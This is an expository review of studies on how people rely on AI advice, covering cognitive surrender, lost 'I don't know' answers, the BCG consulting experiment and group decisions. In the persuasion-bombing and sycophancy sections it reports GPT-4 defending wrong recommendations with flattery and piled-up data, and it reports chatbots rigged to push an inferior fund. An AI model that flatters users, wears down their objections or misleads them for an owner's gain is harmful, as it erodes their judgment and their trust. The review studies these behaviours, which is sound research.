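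Each participant attempted seven puzzles. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, built into the survey page. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. Participants could ask it as much as they liked before typing their own answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and 238 had the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
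|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after opening the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Solved the puzzle | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong (the paper's abstract gives 15). The bottom row includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When people opened it and got a wrong answer, they could have solved at most 20 per cent of the puzzles, because they copied the mistake on the rest.

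The chatbot misled fewer than four people in five, because some participants would have given the same wrong answer without it. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, and the chatbot gave the wrong answer that the puzzle already made tempting. Nobody recorded an answer before opening the chat, so it is impossible to calculate relative self-reliance, the share of good first answers that people kept.

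Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers by twelve points, from 65 to 77 out of 100. Only part of that rise was justified. The chatbot was right about half of the time, so people who had it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles overall, five points more than those without it. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

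### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, 238 of the 450 participants found out immediately whether each answer was correct, and earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each one that was. Everyone in these experiments could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, chosen at random. The table shows the share of puzzles solved. Its last two columns cover only regular users, who opened the chat at least twice.

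| | No chatbot (everyone) | Chatbot right (regular users) | Chatbot wrong (regular users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Regular users under time pressure did much better than unhurried people without a chatbot when the chatbot gave them right answers, but solved only one puzzle in eight when it gave them wrong ones. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, and asking a chatbot takes time, so some of these errors may have been timeouts.

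Payment and feedback made people more selective. Among those who opened the chat, the share who rejected a wrong answer rose from 20 to 42 per cent, and the share who followed a right answer rose from 88 to 92 per cent. Few remedies in earlier experiments improved both.

However, payment and feedback improved people's unaided reasoning at least as much. Across all participants, when the chatbot was wrong, people scored 12 points lower than without a chatbot if they had no payment or feedback, and 19 points lower if they had both. The unaided scores rest on one puzzle per person, so the wider gap may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the harm shrank. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, which told people when they had just copied a mistake.

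### Surrendering a judgment and offloading a task

Shaw and Nave call what they saw cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task but still directs the reasoning. An accountant who adds up a column with a calculator still decides which figures belong in it and whether the total is plausible. Someone who pastes a whole puzzle into a chatbot and copies the reply has handed over the reasoning too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to explain why students retained less mathematics after using generative AI, an effect that calculators and spreadsheets had not had.

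The idea belongs to a larger theory. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, fast and intuitive, and System 2, slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain that can assist or replace the other two. In an essay written with the help of the chatbot Claude, Shimabukuro (2026) objects that they do not give precise enough grounds for calling AI a new cognitive system, when existing theories already treat notebooks and other people as parts of a person's thinking. He also argues that they do not explain precisely enough how surrender happens. The experimental results do not depend on this dispute.

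Shaw and Nave measured surrender on puzzles where someone opened the chat and the chatbot gave a wrong answer. They counted a case as surrender if the person followed the chatbot, and as offloading if the person rejected its answer and solved the puzzle. Across the experiments, 73 per cent of these cases were surrender and 20 per cent were offloading. In the other 7 per cent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. With payment and feedback, surrender fell to 58 per cent and offloading rose to 37 per cent.

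These labels are based on people's results, even though they are defined by how people think. A person who studied the chatbot's rationale, worked through the puzzle and still fell for the tempting answer would count as surrendering. One who ignored the chatbot's reply and solved the puzzle unaided would count as offloading. Di Prisco and Dello Russo's category of blind acceptance had the same weakness.

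### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people who don't know an answer decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people who could decline to answer. The researchers asked them six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, because a model that has learned mostly from text is likely to invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

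Participants in experiment 1a could ask the live model the questions. In 1b, 2 and 3, they could click to see one of its recorded wrong answers, and in experiment 4 such an answer appeared automatically. Some people in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. Each cell of the table gives the figure without AI first, then the figure with AI. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

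| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Answered "I don't know" | Correct | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% → 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% → 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 29.6 → 75.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 37.7 → 73.5 |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | – |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | – |
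| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | – |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | – |

Among the unpaid participants in experiment 3, wrong answers rose from 40 to 87 per cent of the total when people had the AI. Of that 47-point rise, 30 points came from people declining to answer less often and 17 from people giving fewer correct answers. Some participants must have followed the AI even though they knew the right answer or could have guessed it.

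The abstract's statement that confidence nearly doubled fits the paid participants, but among unpaid participants it rose to about two and a half times its former level. Both figures come from experiment 2, in which people without AI declined to answer less often than usual. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking for a confidence rating had encouraged guessing, and left the rating out of the later experiments.

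### What the incentives restored

Payment restored only a little of the lost caution. In experiment 3, where a reminder of the stakes appeared with every question, paid participants asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid ones. They declined 8 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent, and got 16 per cent right, compared with 11. Experiment 4 had similar results. In experiment 2, which mentioned the payment only at the start, people with AI got more answers right when paid but hardly declined more often.

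The researchers had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline. They did not find this in any of the three experiments. Payment made people slightly more willing to decline whether or not they had AI, and the AI's much larger effect remained.

Based on the table, paid participants in experiment 3 who didn't have AI lost about half a cent per question on average, and those who had it lost about six cents. They would have lost nothing by declining every question.

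Low effort could explain part of the fall in "I don't know" answers, because Marcoccia and colleagues counted blanks and random typing as declining to answer. A participant hurrying to collect the basic fee of 30 pence might leave a blank when working alone but copy the AI's answer when one was available. The effect was about as large among participants offered a bonus, who had some reason to care about their answers. But the bonus was only ten cents, which makes this a weak test, and the researchers do not know whether larger stakes or a threat to someone's reputation would have more effect.

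### People who prefer human advice

More trusting participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment both opened the chat and followed its mistakes more often. They filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected how much trust they reported. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes asked people about their preferences first. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Hate neural networks?") (Antipov, 2026) describes their three experiments, which involved more than 1,250 people and appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*.

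Participants said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or from an AI, and most chose a person. They then looked at investments that could win or lose them real money, and made a provisional decision. Next they received a recommendation from an adviser, human or AI, assigned at random, and could change the amount they invested. If someone planned to invest £40, received advice to invest £80 and settled on £60, the advice moved them halfway. (These amounts are invented.)

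In all three experiments, AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice did. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but AI advice influenced them no less than it influenced others. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems sensible.

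An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two experiments of this kind, in which 138 people played 32 rounds of the investment game and 578 played 26. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even wider gap between preference and behaviour. In three paid experiments with 1,176 people, participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's, and were more satisfied with ChatGPT's. Yet most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser.

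Distrust can still matter. Musso and Kappes gave everyone an adviser, but outside the laboratory a person who dislikes AI may never ask it. They also did not test whether the advice was good, so their experiments measure influence, not over-reliance. Not all studies have found that people treat human and AI advice alike. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions about whether to follow advice.

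### When following a chatbot is reasonable

Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the business school where Shaw and Nave work, summarized their findings as "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." But deference also produced the 25-point gain. Shaw and Nave made the chatbot give wrong answers half the time, and the balance of harm and benefit depends on that proportion.

If people responded in the same way to chatbots of any quality, the figures from the first experiment imply that a chatbot would have to be right only 36 per cent of the time for them to do as well as they would alone. With a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would solve 69 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 46 per cent without it. Someone who copied every answer would solve 95 per cent. At that error rate, people would get far more puzzles wrong by not opening the chat than by trusting it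 too much. Shaw and Nave accept part of this point, and write that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Whether a decision is reasonable depends on what the person could know at the time, as Fok and Weld argued with their two identical loan applications. Marcoccia and colleagues anticipate the objection that their participants were delegating sensibly, and reply that the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants had little way of knowing that it was so unreliable about films. Someone who asks a friend about a film and gets a definite answer would not normally go on saying "I don't know". The paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If that had been their real chance of being right, answering would have earned them almost five cents a question. Their decision to answer made sense given what they believed, although the belief was mistaken.

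The belief was also closer to the truth for better chatbots. Marcoccia and colleagues asked newer models the same six questions and published the replies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right, judged by the paper's list of acceptable answers. Each model answered each question only once, but the questions were chosen to make AI fail.

Outside the laboratory, investors seem to have benefited from using a chatbot. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of an American wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. After adopting it, they moved money from individual shares into index funds. Their expected loss of return from poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios. Baldinger compared people who adopted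 the assistant at different times, which provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial. However, the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) reports research in which people made less use of high-quality suggestions than they could have.

The case for deferring to chatbots has limits, though. A chatbot that is excellent at arithmetic may still make up the colour of a car, and a few errors about someone's health or savings can outweigh many correct answers.

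Chatbot errors may also be deliberate. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested chatbots that recommended one of two funds tracking the same index, one of which was better in every possible outcome. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that, among 3,700 participants, the share choosing the better fund fell from 64 to 34 per cent when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference. Planting an error is a realistic way to test how people respond to a chatbot whose owner profits from misleading them. Users would get no warning from such a chatbot's honest answers to other questions.

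### How to tell surrender from sensible deference

The two explanations predict different behavior. A person who defers sensibly should follow a chatbot more as its record improves, and check its answers more when a mistake would be serious or easy to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this cost-benefit account with mazes. A person who has surrendered should copy the answer regardless of the chatbot's record, the stakes or how easy it is to check.

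The two sets of experiments differ in how easily people could check an answer. People could recognize a wrong answer about the turtle in an animated film only if they remembered the turtle. Many of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, such as the one about the price of the biscuit, take only seconds to check, so copying a wrong answer there is better evidence that people were not thinking. However, people often failed to check their own answers even when they worked without a chatbot.

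Some of Shaw and Nave's results suggest that people used their own judgment. They rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, and they rejected wrong answers much more often when they had a reason to care and got feedback on their mistakes. Other results suggest surrender, since most people who opened the chat still followed wrong answers even after feedback had shown them that the chatbot was unreliable.

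A decisive experiment would first record people's own answers, to count how many correct ones they gave up after seeing the chatbot's. It would then give different groups chatbots that were right 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the time, with feedback so that people could learn how accurate their chatbot was. Some errors would be obvious to anyone who read the answer, and others would be impossible to spot. The experiment would also need to record what people did before accepting an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues did not track whether their participants looked anything up, and Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from the final answer. These records would also show which users challenged the chatbot, as some consultants have done.

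The basic finding has held up in the repetitions so far. Shaw and Nave found the same pattern in all three of their experiments, and Marcoccia and colleagues replicated their own experiment 1a in experiment 1b. Marcoccia's team also found lower accuracy and higher confidence with a different model and different questions from Shaw and Nave's, which provides some independent support. But their AI was wrong even more often than Shaw and Nave's, and they say it remains untested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

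## Consultants who tried to check a chatbot's analysis

In 2023, some management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tried to check GPT-4's answers by questioning them. Researchers who studied the logs concluded that GPT-4 usually responded with more arguments for the same answer. The consultants were taking part in a larger experiment, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026).

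### Shoes and clothing brands

The experiment randomly assigned 758 early-career consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts. They had reason to try hard, because the firm reported the top 20 per cent to their supervisors and the bottom 5 per cent lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus.

About half of them (385) developed a new shoe. They had 18 tasks, such as listing ideas for a neglected sport, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well from simple prompts.

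The other 373 advised the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its brands to invest in. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. BCG and the researchers designed the case so that a consultant who pasted everything into GPT-4 would recommend the wrong brand.

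| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of the work (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: chose the right one | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence of the advice (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a jagged frontier. Tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it, even within one project, and the person can't see where it is. The consultants may have calibrated their trust to roughly how good GPT-4 was overall without knowing that they should doubt it on this task.

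On the brand case, the share of correct answers fell by 19 percentage points, from 84 per cent without GPT-4 to 65 per cent for the two GPT-4 groups combined. That is a relative drop of nearly a quarter, though the paper's abstract reports it as 19 per cent. Prompt training slightly improved the shoe work. On the brand case, the trained consultants did 11 points worse than the untrained ones, although that difference could be due to chance (p = .08).

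GPT-4 also made wrong advice more convincing. The paper's figures imply that 105 consultants chose the wrong brand, 85 of whom had used GPT-4. Graders who did not know which brand was right gave the advice from those 85 about 7 for coherence, after adjustment for other differences, and gave correct advice written without AI about 6. A chief executive who judged the advice by how well it was argued would often have preferred the wrong advice.

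The shoe results held up when Dell'Acqua and colleagues had people trained in footwear design grade all the work again, and the advantage of using GPT-4 was even larger. The brand result rests on a single task that the team chose because GPT-4 would struggle with it, so it shows that AI can make skilled people worse at their own job, but not how often this happens in consulting. A newer model might also solve the case.

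### How many people challenged GPT-4

The consultants used a platform built for the experiment, which recorded every prompt and reply. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues used these records in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* to study what happened when people tried to validate GPT-4's output. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the study covered 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, but Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants.

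Both numbers can be right. In the brand case, 125 consultants had GPT-4 with the training and 119 had it without, for a total of 244. Fortune (2026) and MIT Sloan give the same total for a related study of how the consultants worked with GPT-4. The 72 are therefore most likely the consultants, about 30 per cent of the 244, who tried to validate an answer in the chat.

The prompts probably came from all 244 people. If the 72 had written them, each would have sent about 60 prompts in roughly half an hour while reading the replies and writing a note of at least 500 words. An average of 18 prompts each across all 244 is more believable. Fortune's figure of nearly 5,000 interactions also fits the larger group.

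Most of the consultants seem never to have challenged GPT-4 in the chat. But Fortune reports that 60 per cent were "cyborgs", the related study's name for people who went back and forth with GPT-4 continuously. If the two studies counted the same 244 people, much of that back-and-forth involved no checking. However, the logs would not show whether anyone silently reread the interviews, so the share who checked GPT-4's work in some way may be well above 30 per cent.

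People may also see little point in arguing with software. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to move everyone away from their initial view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed or thought it could not hold a real opinion, so they saw nothing they could change by arguing.

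### Persuasion bombing

Randazzo and colleagues found a pattern they call persuasion bombing. According to Walsh, GPT-4 typically responded to a consultant's first challenge with more statistics and analysis supporting its original recommendation. When the consultant pushed further, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness. It met further challenges with a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and its relationship with the user, and kept the same recommendation throughout.

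This invented exchange follows that pattern. A consultant gives GPT-4 the spreadsheet and the interviews, and it recommends the womenswear brand because its sales grew fastest. She remembers a sales director saying that most of the growth came from one large order that won't be repeated. She first asks GPT-4 to justify its choice, and it produces a table of growth rates and profit margins, with womenswear ahead on most of them.

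She spots a wrong margin in the table. GPT-4 apologises, praises her eye for detail, corrects the margin and assures her that it has rechecked the figures. It still recommends womenswear. When she mentions the large order, GPT-4 agrees that it is important and lays out how "we" could manage the risk, with a phased plan, a comparison with the other brands and a confident forecast.

By this stage she has a corrected table and a plan, and GPT-4 has agreed with both of her objections. But it hasn't checked whether womenswear would still be ahead without the large order. She could find out by subtracting the order from the sales figures.

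The researchers sorted GPT-4's tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of rhetorical appeal. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included visible calculations and apologies that made an error seem minor. Appeals to logic (logos) included comparisons and precise-looking figures. Appeals to emotion (pathos) included echoing the consultant's own words and telling them, "You are correct in your assessment".

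The extra data may have mattered more than the flattery. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes consultants receiving enough unrequested analysis to overwhelm their judgment. Separate experiments support the idea that quantity persuades. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. But after coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and human-length messages.

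Although those conversations were contests of persuasion and the consultants had asked GPT-4 for analysis, the practical difficulty is similar. GPT-4 can produce a table of 30 figures in seconds, but checking them all may take a consultant longer than the whole task allows.

### What a justification is worth as evidence

A check is useful if its result depends on whether the answer is right. Asking GPT-4 to defend its answer is often not a useful check, because it can write a fluent defence of a wrong answer almost as easily as of a right one. Bayes' rule, which Agarwal's team applied to radiologists, makes clear why some checks are more useful than others.

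Suppose the consultant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that GPT-4 has picked the right brand. She can ask GPT-4 to justify the choice, ask a second model for its own recommendation, or look in the interviews for evidence against the choice. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Result of the check | How likely if GPT-4 is right | How likely if GPT-4 is wrong | Her new estimate that it is right |
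|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 defends its choice | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-4 backs down | 5% | 10% | 43% |
| The second model agrees | 85% | 60% | 68% |
| The second model disagrees | 15% | 40% | 36% |
| The interviews fit the choice | 95% | 20% | 88% |
| The interviews undermine the choice | 5% | 80% | 9% |

Her starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A defence multiplies them by 95 ÷ 90, which barely changes them. Finding that the interviews fit multiplies them by 95 ÷ 20, or 4.75. If she treats a well-written defence as strong evidence, she will become more confident without having learned much. Further defences would add even less, because they all draw on the same reading of the same data.

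A chatbot's earlier recommendation also influences its later replies, because a language model bases each reply on everything already in the chat. Starting a new chat removes that influence, but the same model may well misread the spreadsheet the same way again.

A different model is more independent, though perhaps not by much. Two models that both rely on the spreadsheet and overlook the interviews will agree on the wrong brand. The second model should have the original documents but not the first model's answer, which it could copy. In Everett's trial with doctors, the AI often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it saw them first. If the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the consultant still has to go to the documents to find out which.

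Going back to the source took fairly little effort in this case, because all of the consultants already had the interviews that contained the crucial details. Those without AI took only seven to twelve minutes longer on average than those with GPT-4, and 84 per cent of them got the answer right. Checking the source would take far more work if the evidence were spread over thousands of pages, or if nobody had collected it yet.

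Asking for a justification can still help if it gives the consultant something to check elsewhere. She could ask GPT-4 to list the figures and interview remarks its recommendation depends on, then look them up. She could also ask which remarks count most strongly against the recommendation. This is close to Fok and Weld's point that an explanation helps when it lets people verify an answer. But if GPT-4 has missed the remark about the large order, its list may omit that remark too, so she would still have to read the interviews.

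Stackpole reports that the researchers recommend checking the AI's output outside the conversation with it. Walsh adds that companies should teach staff to recognise the persuasive tactics and have them ask for neutral, academic replies. A neutral tone might make weak arguments easier to see, but it would not correct the choice of brand.

They also propose "judge agents", AI systems that run continuously alongside other AI systems and criticise their output. These could examine far more output than a person can, and they would not get tired of arguing. Their value would depend on how often they miss the same errors as the system they judge. A company could measure that by testing them on cases with known errors, like the brand case, before relying on them.

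### Whether GPT-4 was trying to persuade anyone

Walsh quotes Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, as saying that the logic of systems like GPT-4 "is designed for adoption and stickiness". The logs can't establish that, because they show what GPT-4 wrote but not why its developers trained it as they did or whether anything in the model resembled an aim to persuade.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 simply repeated a mistake. If it misread the case at first, it would probably misread it again when asked to recheck. Its training had also made it polite and thorough, so it would surround the repeated mistake with apologies and tables. To the consultant, this would look much the same as deliberate persuasion and could mislead her just as badly. But the remedies might differ, since a better reading of the interviews would correct a misreading but wouldn't change a system built to win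 arguments.

The coding of tactics is also open to interpretation. Almost any helpful reply from an analyst contains calculations, comparisons or agreement with something the client said, and the scheme can count each of these as an appeal. In one reply that Walsh lists as deflecting responsibility, the chatbot apologised for the confusion and wrote that the consultant had apparently not provided any financial data, which was true if the consultant had forgotten to paste in the spreadsheet.

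To separate persuasion from ordinary explanation, researchers would need to compare these conversations with ones in which GPT-4 had the right answer. If it responded with the same mixture of data, apology and reassurance, that would be its normal way of answering questions. Users would still have a reason not to rely on GPT-4's defences of its answers, because it would defend right and wrong answers in the same way.

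The escalation needs a similar comparison, because longer conversations contain more text in which to find a new tactic, even if the replies do not become more forceful. Many consultants may also have stopped before the later stages. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in checking AI output, says there were 132 validation attempts. If that is right and the 72 consultants made all of them, they averaged fewer than two each, and at most 30 could have challenged GPT-4 three times.

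Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, objects that the rhetorical categories and the model are both dated. He also doubts that the brand case has a correct answer, and points out that a business student might defend their approach against a professor too. The comparison is fair, but his doubt about the answer is less convincing, because 84 per cent of the consultants working without AI chose the brand that BCG considered correct. That is hard to explain if the choice was a matter of taste.

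The rhetoric's effect on people's decisions is also uncertain. The 19-point drop covers everyone with access to GPT-4, including those who never questioned it. Consultants also chose whether to push back, and those who did may have been more careful or more confused than the others, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of GPT-4's replies. An experiment could do so by giving everyone the same wrong recommendation and randomly assigning them to receive a long defence, a one-line repetition of the answer, or no reply when they first object.

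Until someone runs such a test, persuasion bombing is a weak reason to stop questioning chatbots. Tomaino's experiments are evidence against stopping, since people who argued less were persuaded more. A consultant who raises an objection has at least put her own view into words and can then check it against the interviews.

### When newer models are challenged

The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. A later model might persist in the same way, give in, or change its answer only when the objection is good. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested this in conversations of several turns, using questions about knowledge and safety. Some conversations included messages meant to correct the model, and others included messages meant to mislead it.

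A test needs to challenge a model's right answers as well as its wrong ones. With only one kind of challenge, a model that never changed its answer, or one that always did, could score well. Schemmer's team needed two ratios to measure human reliance for the same reason.

The paper reports a worrying trend towards sycophancy in newer models, meaning that they tend to tell users what they want to hear. This suggests the main danger may be shifting from models persisting when challenged to models giving in too easily. The evidence dates from August 2025, so it doesn't cover later models. The paper's questions also had known answers, whereas a consultant asking about a business strategy may give a model much less information than a clear correction would.

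A reply can also be both sycophantic and persistent. GPT-4 told consultants that they were correct and then repeated its recommendation. A user can therefore learn more from whether the conclusion changed, and what new evidence changed it, than from whether the model said it agreed.

A model that changes its answer too easily would cause a different problem for the consultant with the large order. If she objected to womenswear, it might immediately recommend menswear even if she had misremembered the interview, and she could take the switch as confirmation that she was right. She could test for this by opening a new chat and raising an objection she knows is false. If the model changes its answer then too, she learns almost nothing about the brands from its agreement.

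## Teams of several people and several AI agents

A consultant who argues with GPT-4 knows that GPT-4 wrote the answer, but a colleague who receives her report may not. If the report recommends womenswear and gives good reasons, he can't tell whether she found those reasons in the interviews or copied them from the chat, or how carefully she checked them.

*Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) argues that using AI agents weakens the basis for trust in a team. People normally accept a colleague's judgment because they know the colleague's reputation and expertise, but these are poor guides to a summary that an AI may have written. Guan and Rieh expect teams either to spend time rechecking work they would once have trusted, or to accept it without the discussion that might have exposed a mistake. It is a position paper with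 no experiment, so it can't show how often either happens.

Agreement also becomes harder to interpret, because endorsements can look the same whether people worked independently or passed on the same model's answer. As an invented example, suppose a manager thinks a plan has an even chance of being right, and three analysts then endorse it. Each endorsement is three times as likely if the plan is right as if it is wrong. If the analysts worked independently, Bayes' rule raises the odds from even to 27 to 1, a probability of 96 per cent. If all three passed on the same model's answer, the manager has only one piece of evidence, and the probability is 75 per cent.

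### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested what AI adds to teamwork at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. The figures below come from the later journal version, which covers 791 employees who attended one-day online workshops between May and July 2024.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, and they met on a video call. Participants worked on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. Everyone came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Expert graders who did not know who had used AI scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

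| | Quality, compared with individuals without AI | Proposals in the top 10% | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI (154) | – | 5.8% | 381 words |
| Pairs without AI (115) | 0.24 standard deviations better | 9.5% | 412 words |
| Individuals with AI (155) | 0.37 better | 7.7% | 886 words |
| Pairs with AI (126) | 0.39 better | 15.0% | 925 words |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised quality by about 0.15 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance (p = .24). Giving a human partner to someone who already had AI made almost no difference to average quality.

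The paper suggests that combining AI with teamwork may be especially good for producing exceptional proposals. Pairs with AI reached the top tenth more often than individuals without it, but their lead over pairs without AI could have been due to chance (p = .19), and their lead over individuals with AI was marginal (p = .06).

AI also changed the content of the proposals. Researchers working alone without AI tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Pairs without AI tended to produce proposals that were either mainly technical or mainly commercial, probably because one partner's view dominated, while pairs with AI produced a more even spread. The evidence for the change in pairs is weaker. Pairs without AI scored 0.564 on the usual measure of whether results form two clusters, just above the threshold of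 about 0.56 that suggests they do, and pairs with AI scored 0.482.

### What the experiment says about shared understanding

Individuals who worked with AI but without a partner also wrote balanced proposals. The AI may have supplied whichever half was missing, so a balanced proposal from a pair does not necessarily show that the two partners understood each other.

The researchers graded each pair's proposal as joint work. They recorded the prompts and conversations but do not report testing whether both partners could explain why their idea should work, or whether their explanations would match. A follow-up study could interview the partners separately a week later and compare how they describe the idea's main weakness.

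The best evidence about judgment is how people chose among their five ideas. Pairs without AI picked the idea the graders rated highest about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI and 20 per cent for random choice. AI users still chose better ideas, because the ideas they had to choose from were better on average. The paper suggests that the AI may have praised ideas where a human partner would have objected, or that people absorbed ideas less deeply when they had not produced them alone. The experiment did not test either explanation.

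In many proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from the AI, while others contained no copied sentences. As with the puzzle solvers, copying does not show how carefully people thought, so software that detects AI-written text would give a manager little help in deciding whether to trust a proposal.

People with AI were 9 percentage points less likely than individuals without it to expect their proposal to reach the top 10 per cent. In Shaw and Nave's study, by contrast, access to a chatbot made puzzle solvers more confident. But the two studies asked different questions. A person can be sure that a proposal is good and still expect many colleagues with the same tool to have written one just as good.

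Most of the partners barely knew each other, and they worked together for one day. Members of an established team share habits and know from experience who tends to be right about what, so AI might add less to such a team or disrupt it more. Procter & Gamble also gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the research, though the researchers say they kept full independence.

### Whether groups resist bad advice

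A group might catch an AI's mistakes because only one member has to notice them. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 93 individuals and 92 small groups recruited online. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used. The groups then discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

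Groups followed the COMPAS algorithm more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but their accuracy was not clearly different. COMPAS was right on only 57 per cent of the cases used, so following it more often would be expected to add only slightly more correct answers than errors. With a better algorithm, the same tendency would have made the groups more accurate.

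In the chat logs, members used the algorithm's prediction as a starting point and to break ties when they disagreed, which may explain why groups relied on it. Breaking ties this way meant nobody had to give way to a colleague, but it settled the argument without anyone finding out who had the better reason. Groups whose members had judged earlier cases differently from one another relied on the algorithm less, though they were no more accurate.

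Groups that discussed the cases were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the algorithm, and their accuracy differed less between Black and white defendants. But each group judged only six cases. The groups also saw the prediction before giving any answer of their own, so the experiment can't show how many correct judgments they gave up because of it.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied one person working with several AI advisers. In the main study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five simple models, and answered again. Each model was right 70 per cent of the time.

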